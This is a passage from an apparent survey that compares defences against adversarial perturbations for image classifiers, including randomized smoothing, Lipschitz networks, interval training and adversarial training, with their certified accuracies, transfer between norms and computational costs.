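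Smoothing can certify robustness only up to a maximum radius set by the noise level and number of samples, which is why σ = 0.25 certifies nothing at a radius of 1.0. More noise raises this maximum but lowers clean accuracy.

The margin a Lipschitz network needs to certify an image grows in proportion to the perturbation budget, so at large budgets its margins are too small. In the networks that Lai and colleagues examined, no training image had a margin above 2.0, even when they strengthened a loss term that rewards large margins. A margin of 2.0 certifies an ℓ2 radius of 1.41, which covers ℓ∞ changes of up to 6.5/255. Certifying an image at ℓ∞ 8/255 takes a margin of 2.46, so networks with such margins could not certify any image at that size.

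They also give a theoretical reason, proving that the average margin loss is at least the network's error rate minus terms that shrink as the Lipschitz constant falls or the required margin grows. This is weaker support than the measured margins, because for a network that makes no errors the bound is zero or negative and so rules nothing out.

A larger network can achieve higher certified accuracy at a given perturbation size. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues widened a 32-layer LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels, which takes about 16 times as many weights. Certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the depth from 32 layers to 128 at a fixed width raised it by only 0.6 points.

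Interval training loses clean accuracy fastest as the perturbation budget grows. Raising the budget from 2/255 to 8/255 lowers SABR's clean accuracy from 79.5% to 52.0%. The intervals start four times as wide and widen further in each layer, so the network must use less of the image to keep the correct class scoring highest in the worst case.

### From one norm to another

A guarantee shrinks a great deal when converted from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ or from ℓ∞ to ℓ2. The ℓ2 length of a change is never less than its largest entry, so a network that withstands every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255 also withstands every ℓ2 change of up to 8/255, or about 0.031, which is a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 budget.

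Robustness under attack carries over between norms better than these guarantees do. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* reports that the WideResNet-70-16 of Wang and colleagues, trained for ℓ∞ 8/255, has 70.69% accuracy at that size and 69.78% at ℓ2 0.5. The average network in the ℓ2 list reaches 76.36% at the same ℓ2 radius, although Wang's network is large and was trained on 50 million generated images. Training for a different norm from the attack's therefore gives substantial protection, but less than training for the same norm. BRONet-L's protection carries over to ℓ∞ 2/255 but mostly disappears by 8/255.

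On MNIST, apparent robustness to ℓ2 attacks after ℓ∞ training may come from a weak test. Mądry and colleagues report that their ℓ∞-trained network kept good accuracy under ℓ2 PGD even at a perturbation size of 4.5. But a perturbation of that size could turn 20 background pixels from black to white. Although the first layer responds to those changes, its gradient at a black pixel is exactly zero, so it does not direct PGD towards them. PGD can still alter the grey and white pixels of the stroke, and some of its perturbations were large enough that people could misread the digits. An attack that doesn't use gradients would test the network better.

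Undefended networks are vulnerable to perturbations that are small in several norms at once. In all 18 combinations of ℓ1 attack, undefended network and dataset that Shirian and colleagues tried, capping the change to any single value at 32/255 or less left the attack with at least 95% of its original success rate. Results for adversarially trained networks varied much more, so a result for one defended network may not apply to another.

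When two limits are tested together, the way the cap is enforced can change the result. In the same experiments, an attack that respected the cap at every step had a success rate up to 88 percentage points higher than one whose finished perturbation was clipped to the cap. Clipping at the end removes part of the change without letting the attack compensate elsewhere, so it can make a fragile network look robust.

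Training can include several norms, but some robustness is lost. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that, even in a simple statistical model, robustness to one kind of change must sometimes conflict with robustness to another. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, no network trained on several attacks was as robust to each as a network trained on that attack alone. On MNIST, gradient masking during training left a network trained against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks with only about 50% accuracy.

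*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) combines the norms in a single attack, which computes the steepest step for each norm at every iteration and keeps the one that raises the loss most. Networks trained on this attack reached 47.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who could choose between perturbations of up to 0.03 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1, compared with 40.6% for earlier methods. The 47.0% is close to what the first PGD-trained wide ResNet achieved against ℓ∞ attacks alone, although the two tests used different networks and attacks.

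### Computation

The defences also differ in when they need extra computation. In the next table, a training pass means one forward and one backward pass through the network. Predictions and certificates need only forward passes.

| Defence | Training passes per update | Passes per prediction | Passes per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | no certificate |
| PGD training, 7 steps | 8 | 1 | no certificate |
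| Randomized smoothing | 1 | 100 to 10,000 | about 100,000 |
| Lipschitz network | 1, plus work to control the layers | 1 | none beyond the prediction |
| Interval training | 1, with a lower and an upper value for each unit | 1 | 1 with intervals, more for a tighter check |

Smoothing adds computation to every prediction, so over enough images it needs more than adversarial training, which adds computation only during training. Over 200 epochs on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, seven-step PGD adds 70 million forward-and-backward passes, equivalent to about 210 million forward passes if a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward one. Smoothing with 100 noisy copies of each image adds 99 forward passes per prediction, so it exceeds that total after about 2.1 million images. If every image also needs a certificate, which takes about 100,000 forward passes, smoothing exceeds it after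 about 2,100 images.

This balance is different for the most robust networks. Bartoldson's network was trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, all of which were attacked first. BRONet-L was trained without attacks for 800 epochs on the original images, a total of 40 million counting repeats.

In Lipschitz networks, the method that keeps the layers orthogonal can take up most of the training time. In one small network for CIFAR-100, the LOT layer took nearly five times as long per epoch as BRONet's. The SOC layer trained slightly faster than BRONet's but took almost eight times as long to run after training, because it repeats a convolution several times. LipNeXt saves more time by avoiding Fourier transforms. On a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, a LipNeXt with a billion weights took 8.9 minutes per ImageNet epoch, while a BRONet with 86 million took 10.5.

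### Choosing a defence

If no proof of robustness is needed, adversarial training with generated images is the clear choice on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. It has more than twice the accuracy under attack of any certified network in the table, and far higher clean accuracy than SABR. If clean accuracy matters most, a hybrid of a robust and a non-robust classifier may be better. One such hybrid, MixedNUTS, has 95.2% clean accuracy, the highest among the 98 ℓ∞ entries that Bunzel compared.

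Adversarial training also does well against attackers who can't build a similar defended network. When Mądry and colleagues used PGD to generate adversarial images against an undefended copy of their wide ResNet, the PGD-trained version classified 86.0% of them correctly, only 1.3 points below its clean accuracy.

A user who needs proof of robustness at ℓ∞ 2/255 has to decide how much clean accuracy to give up. SABR certifies 62.6% of images and has 79.5% clean accuracy. The largest LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at almost the same perturbation size and has 92.7% clean accuracy, but it is a much larger network and was trained on generated images. At 8/255, interval training certifies the most images of any method in the table, but the resulting classifier is of little practical use because it gets about half of ordinary images wrong.

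For proofs of robustness in the ℓ2 norm on small images, a Lipschitz network is the better choice up to a radius of about 0.4, because one pass gives both the prediction and a certificate that does not depend on sampling. Smoothing works better at larger radii and on ImageNet, where the ResNet-50 of Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of the images at a radius of 1.0 in 2019, against 22.4% for a LipNeXt with two billion weights in 2026. Smoothing is also the only one of these defences that can certify an existing classifier without retraining it, by placing a denoiser in front of the classifier.

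At ℓ∞ 16/255 on CIFAR-10, the certified defences are poor: by the limits in the table, certified accuracy is at most 35.7% for SABR and 14% for smoothing. The remaining option is adversarial training at that budget. It is useful to check a sample of the attacked images by eye, because the attack may have erased some of the objects, and a network can't be expected to recognise those.
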